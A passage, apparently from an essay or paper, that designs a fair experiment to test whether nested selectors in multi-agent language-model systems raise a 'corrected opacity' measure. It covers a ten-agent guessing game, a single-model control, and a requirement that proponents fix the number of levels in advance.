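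A fair test would compare systems with nested selectors, a single selector and no selector, using the same model and the same number of model calls in each. Without a selector, the members would exchange messages until enough of them backed one action. If the corrected opacity didn't rise with the number of levels, the levels would not be having the predicted effect. If the system without a selector scored as high as the one with nested selectors, that would count against the contrast between individuals and swarms, at least as far as this measure can capture it.

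The guessing game would be a convenient task for this. An experimenter could add a selector that reads all ten agents' proposals and sets all ten numbers. The group would probably win much more often, but a single model controlling all ten numbers might do just as well. The experiment would have to include that single model as a comparison, to check whether the ten agents contribute anything to the improvement.

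Because defenders of the proposal haven't given a value for λ, they could still answer any negative result by saying that interiority needs more levels than the experiment had. To rule this out, they would have to commit to a maximum before the experiment starts. Six levels would take 63 components per agent, which is feasible for a game this simple.
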